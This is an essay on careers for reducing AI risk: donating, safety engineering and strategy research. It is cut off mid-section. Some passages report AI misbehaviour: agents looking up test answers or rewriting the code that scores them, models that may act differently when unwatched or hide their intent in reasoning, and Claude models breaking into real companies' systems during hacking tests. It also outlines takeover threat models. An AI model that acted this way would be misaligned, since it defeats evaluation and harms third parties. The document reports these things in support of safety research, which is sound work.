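# Donating, engineering work and direct research as ways to reduce AI risk

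## The three ways of contributing and how they are compared

People who want to lower the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence can contribute in roughly three ways. They can earn money and give it to others who work on the problem, do the engineering that safety research depends on, or research the risk and how to respond to it. Much of the writing on how to choose among these comes from the effective altruism movement, and in particular from its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours. People in the movement use evidence and argument to work out where their time or money would do the most good.

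"AI risk" here means the risk of a civilisation-scale disaster, up to human extinction, and excludes smaller harms such as biased hiring software. Such a disaster could happen if people lose control of AI systems or if a small group uses AI to seize power. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought debated these two dangers on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Grace thought an AI takeover was both more likely and worse than a human power grab, while Davidson thought the two dangers were comparable. The argument that people could lose control doesn't assume that AI systems are malicious. A system that pursues some goal relentlessly will usually do better with more money, computing power and access, and people keep giving such systems more responsibility because they are useful. If they end up running much of the economy and the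 armed forces, losing control of them could be fatal.

Effective altruists then ask what one more person or one more dollar would add, because individuals control only their own work and donations. They also favour problems that few others work on. According to the introductory page *EA Concept: Thinking at the Margin*, the next contribution to a problem is more likely to do a lot of good when fewer people are working on it.

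### A working week in each

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income to work the donor thinks effective. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* adds that the job should be morally neutral or better, and gives 20% to 50% of salary as the typical donation. Its example is Jeff Kaufman, a former Google software engineer who could give away $125,000 of a $250,000 salary. Such a donor writes code for an employer as usual, and spends a few evenings a year reading about organisations and deciding which to fund. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about half their donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, so most of their money did not go to AI work. A donor worried about AI would do the same thing with different recipients, and could change them the next year.

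The other two options are direct work, meaning jobs whose own output is supposed to reduce the problem. Engineering work consists of building and running the software, experiments, tools and infrastructure that safety research uses, usually on an agenda someone else has set. For example, a colleague might want to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. The engineer writes a program to put the model through a few thousand test tasks, works out why half the runs crashed, and runs them all again after the two of them discover that a badly worded instruction produced most of the effect. Such engineers work at major AI companies, in academia or at independent nonprofits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Some don't study model behaviour. Amodo Design, a British hardware lab, builds tools for checking what AI chips are doing, so that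 countries could verify an agreement to pause training. Its chief executive, Tom Milton, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on that problem.

Research on the risk itself comes in two overlapping kinds. Conceptual research clarifies what the risk is and what would count as a solution, mainly by argument rather than experiment. Strategic research asks which actions, priorities and sequences of events would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, and is often called macrostrategy when its scope is the whole long-term future. For example, a strategy researcher might ask what governments should have in place before AI systems start doing most AI research. The researcher spends two days reading and two days writing a draft, then sends it to five people, one of whom objects that the whole argument rests on an assumption in the second paragraph. No experiment will settle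 whether the objection is right. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* warns that conclusions in this field are hard to check because the AI systems and political situations under study often don't exist yet. It gives a rough guess that only dozens of people do dedicated, AI-relevant work of this kind.

In practice, people combine these ways of contributing or move between them. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics early through wastewater, and the couple still donate, though much less. Many staff at 80,000 Hours have pledged a tenth of their income, and a safety engineer can do the same. Redwood Research mainly studies how to control and align AI systems, but also publishes work on strategy. A donor can become a grantmaker, who finds, assesses and approves projects for a donor or foundation to fund. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* suggests that aspiring grantmakers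 practise by evaluating projects informally, and points to Michael Dickens, who writes about his own giving in great detail. The choice is therefore about how to spend most of one's working hours, and it needn't be permanent.

### The next dollar and the next person

Marginal value is the good done by one more dollar or one more worker, given what is already there. If a team has ten engineers, the marginal value of hiring is what the eleventh would add, which may be very different from the average contribution of the first ten. In the standard example, water keeps everyone alive, but in a rich country another gallon is worth almost nothing, while another diamond is worth a great deal.

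Averages mislead donors for the same reason. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, many of them for AI safety. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (August 2023), describes what the fund would support at different levels of income. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average score clears a threshold, which falls as the fund receives more money. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and calculated how much money the fund would need to support each one and all those ranked above it. Zhang then combined real applications into fictional but representative grants. The table gives one from each level.

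| Raised over six months | A grant that becomes affordable at that level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | A year's stipend for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a blog series on the importance of this century ($15,000) |
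| $7.5 million | A project-management workshop for staff of longtermist organisations ($10,000) |
| $10 million | Travel for a student to present a paper the fund's managers don't think especially impactful ($2,000) |

The fund had roughly $1 million in hand or promised, so the computer scientist in the first row would have received a stipend without a new donor. The new donor's money would have gone to projects like the translation. Anyone who judged the donation by the fund's best or average grant would therefore have overestimated its value. Zhang and Parikh admit that the ranking was rough, since managers score carefully only near the threshold, but the overestimate doesn't depend on the exact order.

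Hiring also has diminishing returns. A research group that needs an economist, a biologist and a psychologist gains less from a fourth hire than from any of those three, so the average value of a hire can overstate what the next one adds. The average can also be too low when two inputs depend on each other, as funders and workers do, because a shortage of one raises the value of the next unit of it.

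### Who else would have done it

Marginal value as defined so far does not account for what other people would do in response. Replaceability is how much of a worker's output the next-best candidate would have produced anyway. If the runner-up for an engineering post would have done 80% as much, the successful applicant adds the remaining 20%, plus whatever the runner-up now does elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes past the paramedics and revives an accident victim, but damages the victim's spine. The bystander saved a life, but the outcome would have been better had the paramedics done it. Donations are also replaceable, since another funder might have paid for the same project.

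Personal fit measures how well a person would do in a role compared with others who could do it. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it as a ratio, so someone who would get 50% more done than the average likely candidate has a fit of 1.5.

A person's comparative advantage is the job in which they add the most, given the best use of everyone else, and it can be a job they are worse at than their colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* works through an example of a community with 30 people like "Carlie" and 30 like "Dave". Each person can do direct work or earn to give, and each direct worker costs $2 to employ.

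| Type of person | Value produced in direct work | Money donated when earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

Carlies are better than Daves at both direct work and earning to give. If 20 Carlies earn to give, they raise $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work, producing 60 units of value. If instead all 30 Daves earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work, producing 90 units. The second arrangement produces more because a Carlie who leaves direct work gives up three units to raise $4, or 0.75 units per dollar, while a Dave gives up one unit to raise $2, or 0.5 units per dollar. So the Daves should donate, even though a Carlie would donate twice as much.

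At 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt were both considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, and divided the roles that way, although Todd might have done more good by earning if he had been choosing alone. This reasoning works only if other people respond to one's choice. If everybody else will do direct work regardless, someone who would otherwise do direct work may have to become the donor. Since nobody can see the abilities and plans of the whole field, 80,000 Hours advises people to start with the role where they would do the most good ignoring coordination, then adjust for what they can learn about the other candidates.

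### How the advice changed

People were earning to give before the term existed. Friedrich Engels, for example, worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. 80,000 Hours made the idea famous, and for some years was best known for it. William MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote an early article advising readers to work on Wall Street instead of at a charity. Part of the argument was that charities differ enormously in cost-effectiveness. Training one guide dog cost about $40,000, while curing one person of blindness from trachoma cost under $25. A donor can pick the best charity and switch later, whereas an employee is tied to one. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* quotes this argument in order to dispute it.

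By 2015, 80,000 Hours wanted to correct the impression it had given about earning to give. In a blog post that July, it reported a straw poll of four staff on what share of altruistic graduates, open to any career, should plan to earn to give for the long term (80,000 Hours, 2015). The answers ranged from 10% to 20%. Effective altruist organisations were saying that they lacked talent more than money, and large donors had arrived. In AI safety, which had been extremely niche a couple of years before, these included Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. MacAskill also regretted that the early publicity had emphasised earning to give so heavily, as he had underestimated how well people would remember the idea.

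Peter Hurford disagreed, replying in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long-term* that the right share was nearer 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations* complained that some readers now thought earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, when 80,000 Hours still thought it best for the substantial number of people with a comparative advantage in it. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to earn to give, and 80,000 Hours, which had featured him on its website, said afterwards that it was ashamed of having promoted him.

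AI had topped 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems since 2016. In 2025 the organisation announced that it would put its new effort into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and saw limited time to influence events before laws and norms became fixed, but it still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. One commenter would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with the original still advising people who don't share that view of the world. The reply was that the resources in question were the existing staff and website. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours listed technical safety research, macrostrategy and grantmaking among its AI-focused careers, and earning to give under "other top paths".

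### Where people disagree

Which option is best for a given person depends first on whether AI safety is now shorter of money or of people, which is hard to judge while its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, plans to spend over $1 billion on it in 2026. It also depends on how replaceable that person would be as a worker, and on what size of donation would match a year of their work. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or doesn't know what to think, has to ask whether that doubt counts equally against all three options. People also disagree about which jobs require a worked-out view of the risk and which a person can do well while trusting other people's views. Engineers have to decide whether to join a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, where safety work may also help the company build more powerful systems. All of these answers may change with the speed of AI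 progress, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results will do little good if the decisive events happen within three.

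## The case for earning money and donating it

Suppose a corporate lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour spends a Saturday doing basic office work for a charity. 80,000 Hours points out that the lawyer could instead work one more hour at the law firm and donate enough to pay a hundred people for an hour at roughly the minimum wage. The lawyer might also enjoy that more. Earning to give applies this reasoning to a whole career. An accountant who worries about AI might not be good at safety research, but could donate money to pay a skilled researcher.

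How much work a donation can fund depends on what it costs to support someone better suited to do it. The $125,000 that Jeff Kaufman could give away each year at Google would have covered nearly two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. AI safety work is more expensive. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's representative grants was a $120,000 stipend for a machine learning PhD, so the same donation would support about one such researcher. The donor also has to find a suitable person who lacks funding, and 80,000 Hours concedes that there may not have been any good chief executives waiting for money in the areas Kaufman cared about.

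In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, a philosopher's defence of the movement, Chappell (2023) argues that it matters little or not at all, in itself, whether someone helps directly or pays for help. Chappell considers it self-indulgent to insist on helping in person when one's money would do the beneficiaries more good. Even someone who gives extra credit for helping in person should accept that a large enough indirect benefit outweighs it. Chappell concludes only that, among the careers a person may permissibly take, higher pay is a moral reason to choose one, provided the person reliably gives the extra away.

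### Who can do it

AI safety is a small field, so many people can't see an easy way into it. A doctor or an engineer can start donating with their next pay cheque, without persuading a safety organisation to hire them. They can also redirect their money as the field changes.

Most people who earn to give have standard professional jobs. The best-paid tenth of American plumbers earned over $99,000 in 2021, which 80,000 Hours notes is more than the average graduate earns. Some employers match their staff's donations, which doubles them. A parent who couldn't support a family on a nonprofit salary might still be able to donate a fifth of a larger one. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical graduate who gives 10% of their income to the Against Malaria Foundation could save about 40 lives over a career. Nobody has a comparably reliable estimate for donations to AI safety.

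Some supporters go further and say money is the strongest tool for anyone who isn't a genius or a saint. One of them, writing in 2026 after meeting a woman who gives around $200,000 a year to animal charities, complained that too many people at an effective altruism conference wanted a job in the movement and hadn't asked why they would be unusually good at one. The argument is based on specialisation, which this supporter sees no reason to abandon when the aim is to do good. A reader replied that people who earn to give are probably busy with their careers and don't go to the conferences.

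By the same argument, getting better at one's job looks very valuable. A technology worker in London who takes home €55,000 and spends €45,000 can give €10,000. If they improve enough to take home €100,000 without spending more, they can give €55,000, and at €200,000 they can give €155,000. The first raise less than doubles their take-home pay but increases their donation more than fivefold.

But the author makes an exception for AI safety in a footnote, because the field needs very good people and money alone can't solve that. This is a large concession for anyone choosing how to reduce AI risk. The test of being a genius or a saint is also too strict. Direct work is justified if a person would add more in the job than their donations would have, which depends on how good the runner-up is and how much salary the person would give up. Earning money to donate is still useful advice for people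 who have a good income and no strong reason to think they would be better than the next candidate.

### Small donations beside billionaires' money

In the early 2020s, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, which raises the question of what another $1,000 could add. Townsend (2022) addresses this question in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, written for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Townsend compares donations with what the money would otherwise buy, such as a new kitchen or more takeaways. By that standard, a charity that saves a life for about $5,000 is extremely good value, however rich its other donors are.

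Townsend then argues that longtermists, who give most weight to effects on the distant future, should be able to do at least as well. They could fund the same malaria charities if they thought the long-run effects were good, fund work on climate change, which helps people both soon and much later, or give to the Long-Term Future Fund. Townsend expects the fund to do better still, but admits that its cost-effectiveness is difficult to estimate. The argument is therefore best supported for malaria and least certain for someone who wants to reduce AI risk in particular. Townsend also doesn't claim that earning to give is better than direct work, and thinks that people well suited to high-impact direct work will probably do more good that way.

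Another argument is that a small donor can do about as much good per dollar as a large foundation without employing any researchers. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received an $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Either the centre has $1,000 more to spend, or the foundation gives it $1,000 less next time and spends that money on something else. In both cases the donation does about as much good as the last $1,000 the foundation gave away.

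This works only if the donor approves of the foundation's other projects. A donor who cares only about AI may end up paying for pandemic preparedness. Small donors might also do better than the foundations by funding work that foundations can't or won't. *We need unhobbled donors* urges them to do so quickly, before a wave of new philanthropic money reaches the field.

### Ten years as a trader

Alex Gordon-Brown took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2013, committing to donate 20% of his income and hoping to give far more. He worked as a trader in London, first at a quantitative trading firm and later at a hedge fund. Over the next decade he and his wife, Denise, gave away about £1.5 million, or 46% of their combined gross income. Of the rest, about £700,000 went on taxes, £550,000 on spending and £550,000 on savings. The couple, who have three children, are in the top 1% of British households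 by income but spend about as much as a household at the 90th percentile.

Gordon-Brown likes trading, which resembles what he does for fun, playing games and looking for inconsistencies in what other people believe. Before he heard of earning to give, he thought he had to choose between useful work that would make him miserable and enjoyable work that was worthless. He doubts that even a fifth of the people who earn to give are reluctantly sacrificing a more meaningful career, and thinks those who are should probably stop. He says he would have given much less without other effective altruists, since hardly anyone else he knew was using a significant share of their resources to try to improve the wider world.

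Gordon-Brown burned out in 2018, which greatly reduced his income and what he could donate, and he saved more afterwards. He also wanted savings because leading effective altruists kept saying that the movement was short of talent, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable taking a very large pay cut without savings. In his *AMA 10 years of earning to give* (2024), a question-and-answer session, he said he would now take an ideal direct job for about £45,000 a year, though more realistic jobs might have to pay up to two and a half times that.

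Kaufman's record is similar. He reports in *AMA* that he earned to give from 2009 to 2022, with a break of a few months, and that he and his wife donated $2.1 million, usually giving half their pre-tax income. The plan worked for these two people, but nobody knows how many others started and gave up. Their money also went almost entirely to global poverty and to building the effective altruism movement. Their records show that a family can give away nearly half its income for a decade, but not how much safety an AI donor's money would buy.

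### Deciding where the money goes

Gordon-Brown spends about 50 hours a year choosing recipients. He uses half of that time to check whether his reasons for favouring a cause still hold, for example whether a big new funder has moved in, and the other half to assess particular opportunities. He mostly prefers established institutions. He thinks the common practice of giving promising individuals one-off grants is pretty dysfunctional, because funders spend a lot of time assessing people who then have less job security than most contractors. A donor focused on AI risk who agreed with him would have to pass over many of the stipends that the Long-Term Future Fund pays. Any donor who picks organisations directly has to judge both whether their work is good and whether they need the money.

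Donors who give to a fund leave most of this work to its managers. They still have to judge whether the managers are competent and see the risk in roughly the same way they do, and they can read the fund's past grants to find out. In *AMA earning to give*, Kaufman says that donating through funds probably did less good than he could have done as an independent donor, using his freedom and contacts, but that giving independently would have taken more time and energy than he was willing to put in.

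Donors can also enter a donor lottery. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* describes how people donate to a pot of fixed size, with each donor's chance of winning equal to their share of it. Someone who puts $2,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 2% chance of recommending where all $100,000 should go. On average they still direct $2,000, but they have to research where to give only if they win, when the larger sum justifies careful research. If the entries don't fill the pot, a benefactor guarantees the rest and gets the remaining chances. In one of the last lotteries Giving What We Can ran, 21 donors put in about $108,600, and the winner recommended grants of $200,000.

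*Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* states that entrants must expect to make better decisions about $100,000 than about $1,000, and must prefer a 1% chance of directing the larger sum well to the certainty of directing the smaller one slightly less well. Its author accepts the theory behind donor lotteries but has never entered one.

AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) is more hostile to donor lotteries in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*. A lottery chooses at random who will research where the money should go, whereas a fund chooses its managers for their skill, and no winner since the 2018–19 lottery had published an account of their decision. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that the winner needn't be unusually skilled. Nanda would multiply each donation by ten if given ten times as much money, so a 10% chance of having that much does the same good on average for a tenth of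 the effort. The winner can also give the whole pot to a fund. AnonymousEAForumAccount doubted that winners would be humble enough to do so, or that they could outperform a fund manager without months of research.

Nanda is right that a lottery saves effort for donors who would otherwise do their own research, but it saves little for those who would have used a fund anyway. The lottery may also soon be unavailable, since Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* lists it among the projects the organisation is winding down or handing over.

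### Harm, drift and motivation

A high-paying job might itself do harm. 80,000 Hours says that people should almost never do harm for the sake of a greater good, even if their donations seem to outweigh it. Chappell also excludes careers such as contract killing and drug dealing, and points out that most careers are presumably permissible. Neither reply settles the less clear cases. For someone worried about AI, the difficult case is a well-paid job at a frontier AI company, where the work could increase the danger that the donations are meant to reduce.

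Trading is another disputed case. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year*, Gordon-Brown concluded that his work was very probably good for the world. Traders connect buyers and sellers who arrive at different times, much as other businesses move goods between places, though one more trader may add little to markets that are already fast. By 2024 he was happier with that conclusion, but he thought it was too early to judge his more recent work and said he might one day feel bad about it.

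People's values can also change once they are earning a lot. The columnist David Brooks warned that someone who joins a hedge fund to fight malaria would gradually become "more hedge fund, less malaria", because people grow to resemble those around them. Gordon-Brown agrees that they do, and says this is why he sought out people who give. 80,000 Hours recommends doing the same and making a public pledge. It reports seeing many people stick to their plans over ten years, but doesn't say how many dropped out.

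The risk still affects when Gordon-Brown donates. He thinks the annual chance of his values drifting is higher than the expected return on shares after inflation. If invested money grows by 5% a year, for example, but there is a 6% chance each year that its owner will lose interest in giving it away, waiting reduces the expected donation. So the freedom to save now and choose a cause later, which 80,000 Hours counts as an advantage of earning to give, is worth less to people who aren't sure they will still want to donate later.

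A contributor to the forum topic *Effective giving* complains that earning to give "is lonely and requires repeated decisions". Someone with a direct job just goes to work each day, surrounded by colleagues who care about the same thing, while a donor has to keep deciding to give among people who find it odd. Gordon-Brown says that some effective altruists who cite his donations when defending the movement have also spent years trying to get him to stop earning to give, or to stop giving to GiveWell's charities. He says this hurt his motivation until he talked to them less.

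Direct work can be discouraging too. In *abrahamrowe's Quick takes*, Abraham Rowe writes that after several years of direct work, its results seemed unclear, and the effect of $30,000 in donations felt more tangible. 80,000 Hours tells people to do something else if earning to give wouldn't motivate them.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and had set out to earn to give, donated to 80,000 Hours early in his career. FTX later gave money to the group of charities that 80,000 Hours belonged to. When FTX went bankrupt, billions of dollars of customers' money were missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. 80,000 Hours says that even if he told himself the rewards justified the risks, he was wrong on any view.

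FTX's collapse is strong evidence against trusting people with other people's money because they plan to donate the profits. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may reasonably gamble with their own career, since a small chance of an enormous fortune can be worth more to charity than a safe salary, but Bankman-Fried's customers had not agreed to gamble with their deposits. FTX's failure may also have harmed the reputation of earning to give and of the causes he supported, which shows the risk of being associated with one very rich donor.

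The fraud is much less relevant to an engineer who gives away a third of a salary. The engineer has no customers' deposits to misuse and no fortune to protect, and 80,000 Hours doesn't consider corruption a big concern in ordinary jobs. A single case also can't show how often people who set out to become rich for charity commit crimes. But advising everyone to stay in ordinary jobs could mean losing a lot of good, since 80,000 Hours thinks one very successful founder could do more good than everyone else who earns to give combined. It is still unsure how strongly to recommend the more ambitious path. It thinks people who take that path should have advisers willing to confront them and formal checks on how they run the company, and should plan early to let others help decide where the money goes.

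## The case for engineering work

Much safety research now consists of experiments on AI models, and a mistake in the experiment software can produce wrong results that look correct. Engineers therefore affect the accuracy of the research as well as its speed.

### From a question to a result

To help the researcher who asks whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, the engineer makes two versions of each test task, one of which hints that someone is monitoring the model. Even small choices in how the tasks are written can affect the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave leading models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and their measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the tests. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so the gap came from the whole measuring procedure rather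 than from a change in the models' safety. If the two versions of the monitoring test also differed in format, the researcher might report a change in behaviour that didn't exist.

The engineer then writes a harness, the program that runs the tasks and passes the answers to a grader. One of the harnesses that Gringras tested split each question into parts for several copies of a model. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points, but the splitting step had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. *Position* (2026), a paper on why evaluation scores go out of date, describes a worse bug. Two components of a 3,700-line harness interpreted the same information differently, and the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Neither the usual automated tests nor reading the output revealed the bug, and the developers found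 it only by searching the database.

Bugs can also make models look worse than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring error that understated one Claude model's performance by 16% on tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. In January 2026, METR updated 53 of its tasks and removed 15. These generally had confusing descriptions, easy ways to cheat or faulty scoring, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

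The computers used to run a test can change its result even when the code is correct. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on programming and similar computer tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces this to memory limits. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its limit, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. The company then ran the same model on the same tasks under six different limits. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict limits and 0.5% with no limit, and the model's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit.

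The crashes had mostly not been hiding successes. Tripling the memory allowance removed most of the crashes without clearly changing the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra memory let the model use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, which made the test easier. An engineer who stopped investigating once the crashes stopped would have missed this.

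Researchers then have to check the results against the logs, which record each step the model took. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which logs showed agents looking up a test's answers online or rewriting the code that scored them. In the monitoring experiment, the logs might show that the model never noticed the hint. Equal scores would then leave the question open. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a project that compares AI agents, reports a serious flaw in a customer-service test that the project found in the logs only after it had finished running the test. An agent supplied with the test had some of the real test questions among its worked examples.

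Logs help only if someone decided beforehand what to save. *Position* changed the format of its records 13 times in five weeks, each time because a later analysis needed something the records lacked.

Experiments that train a model can go wrong in less visible ways. Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs that it intends to misbehave. If training rewards or penalises that text, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models.

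In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research speculates that noticing this mistake would have taken a few hours of work and preventing it a couple of weeks. It suggests having someone inspect 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8% are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Rare errors need automatic checks, and OpenAI discovered similar mistakes in its own training after building a system to scan for them, according to the review.

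### Making the experiment bigger

A result on a small model may not hold for a large one, and repeating the experiment at scale can raise new engineering problems. In 2023 Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of a small model into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model, and found tens of millions of features.

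The training data for such a tool must be shuffled, or the tool will learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling was trivial while the data fitted on one processor, but the team later had 100 terabytes, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. At first, each machine read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled version, which took hours and eventually days. The engineers then had each machine read only its own portion, shuffle it and split it into 100 files. The first files from all the machines together make up one hundredth of the final order, which the machines can shuffle separately from the rest. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two rounds can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle 1,000, so the team's data would need three.

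Anthropic admits that none of this was cutting-edge. It did the work only after smaller experiments had gone well, since many research ideas fail. A good research engineer therefore has to know when crude code is good enough. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez, says that Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when describing what makes a strong collaborator.

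Using a bad measure at a larger scale doesn't make it more reliable. Researchers often score the features they find in an AI model by how easily another model can explain them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that a high average score doesn't guarantee that the features reflect anything the model has learned, and recommends routine comparisons with randomised models. An engineer who adds that comparison may contribute more than one who halves the time the scoring takes.

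### Andy Jones's argument

In November 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, people could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. Afterwards they could look for early versions of those problems in a real system. But the experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

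Jones suggested that readers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Jones said that anyone who could do this for PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, could probably do it for Anthropic's internal code, but that they should also have thoughtful views on AI and the future. Programmers who didn't know machine learning could learn enough in a few months if they were comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability. One reader pointed out that the test also seems to require knowing a library well enough to see what it lacks. Another complained that "great" was vague, and Jones replied that attempts to define it more exactly had focused on details and missed the larger point.

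Jones also thought many engineers wrongly imagined that researchers invented prototypes and left engineers to tidy up the code. They therefore applied for research posts, where employers judged them on things they were worse at. Anthropic had no hard line between research and engineering. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communications protocol.

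Jones was recruiting, so the essay is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to hire but weaker evidence of how much another engineer would add. One reader was surprised to hear of a shortage of engineers, since most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many of them didn't know about the need, that few had worked on numerical or distributed systems, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". The shortage was of unusually able engineers, so it doesn't show that an average programmer would be hard to replace.

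In 2022 Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant, said that safety also needed designers and product managers, for example to show the steps an AI system took to reach an answer. In 2024 Anthropic was looking to add at least five senior engineers to its interpretability team of 18. In 2025 a reader asked Jones whether the observations from 2021 still held, but got no reply.

### What employers ask for now

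Employers still want engineers, but ones who need little supervision. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarises 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS, which trains safety researchers, found a strong preference for people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. These engineers also had to be able to navigate a large codebase written by others.

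BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives a similar account. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. The managers wanted, for example, an engineer who has shipped good code at a demanding company and can turn vague requirements into a working system. Candidates didn't need years of experience in AI safety, but they had to care about the risk and be able to explain why the work matters.

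Engineering jobs in AI safety vary considerably. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours. About 21% listed software engineering among the main skills, and nearly half of those also listed research. Information security appeared in 19% of all the postings. Among postings from AI companies, it appeared in 49%, more often than software engineering. These figures show what kinds of work exist, but a job that many employers advertise may still be easy to fill.

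**Research engineers** build and run experiments alongside researchers. The nonprofit institute FAR.AI advertises a research engineer job that pays $100,000 to $190,000. It asks for substantial experience in software or machine learning, preferably in Python, and welcomes strong engineers who are new to machine learning. Applicants take a 72-minute programming test, have two interviews and do up to a week of paid trial work.

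The large companies ask for more. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years' experience in software or machine learning and some experience working with research teams. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* looks for some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work. A version posted in June 2026, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), offered $350,000.

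Beginners can repeat a published experiment, change one thing and post the results. Many then apply for fellowships, which provide a mentor and a project for a few months, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

**Infrastructure engineers** run the computers that everyone else's experiments depend on. BlueDot's examples of the work include spreading an experiment across many processors and making an overnight run recover when part of it fails. These engineers need experience with cloud services and distributed systems but only the basics of machine learning, so an ordinary job running large systems is the natural preparation. The new hire who most excited Jones's colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

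Frontier companies also employ engineers to put safety measures into their products without making the models worse at other things. MATS Research found that companies mostly fill these jobs with existing staff, so outsiders may have to join in another role first.

**Tool builders** write software that researchers reuse, such as Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, or Docent, which helps people search logs. BlueDot advises them to treat researchers as customers, repeating a study to see where the work is slow and asking why some researchers avoid the existing tools. Many of the tools are open source, so an engineer can start fixing them before getting a job offer. If the maintainers accept the changes, the engineer can show them to employers.

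**Security engineers** protect models from theft and keep dangerous tests contained. During hacking exercises that Anthropic (2026) reviewed, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented this, though it also blames the models' recklessness. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for this work, so people with several years in ordinary information security should probably apply directly for jobs and learn about AI as they go.

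### Who it suits

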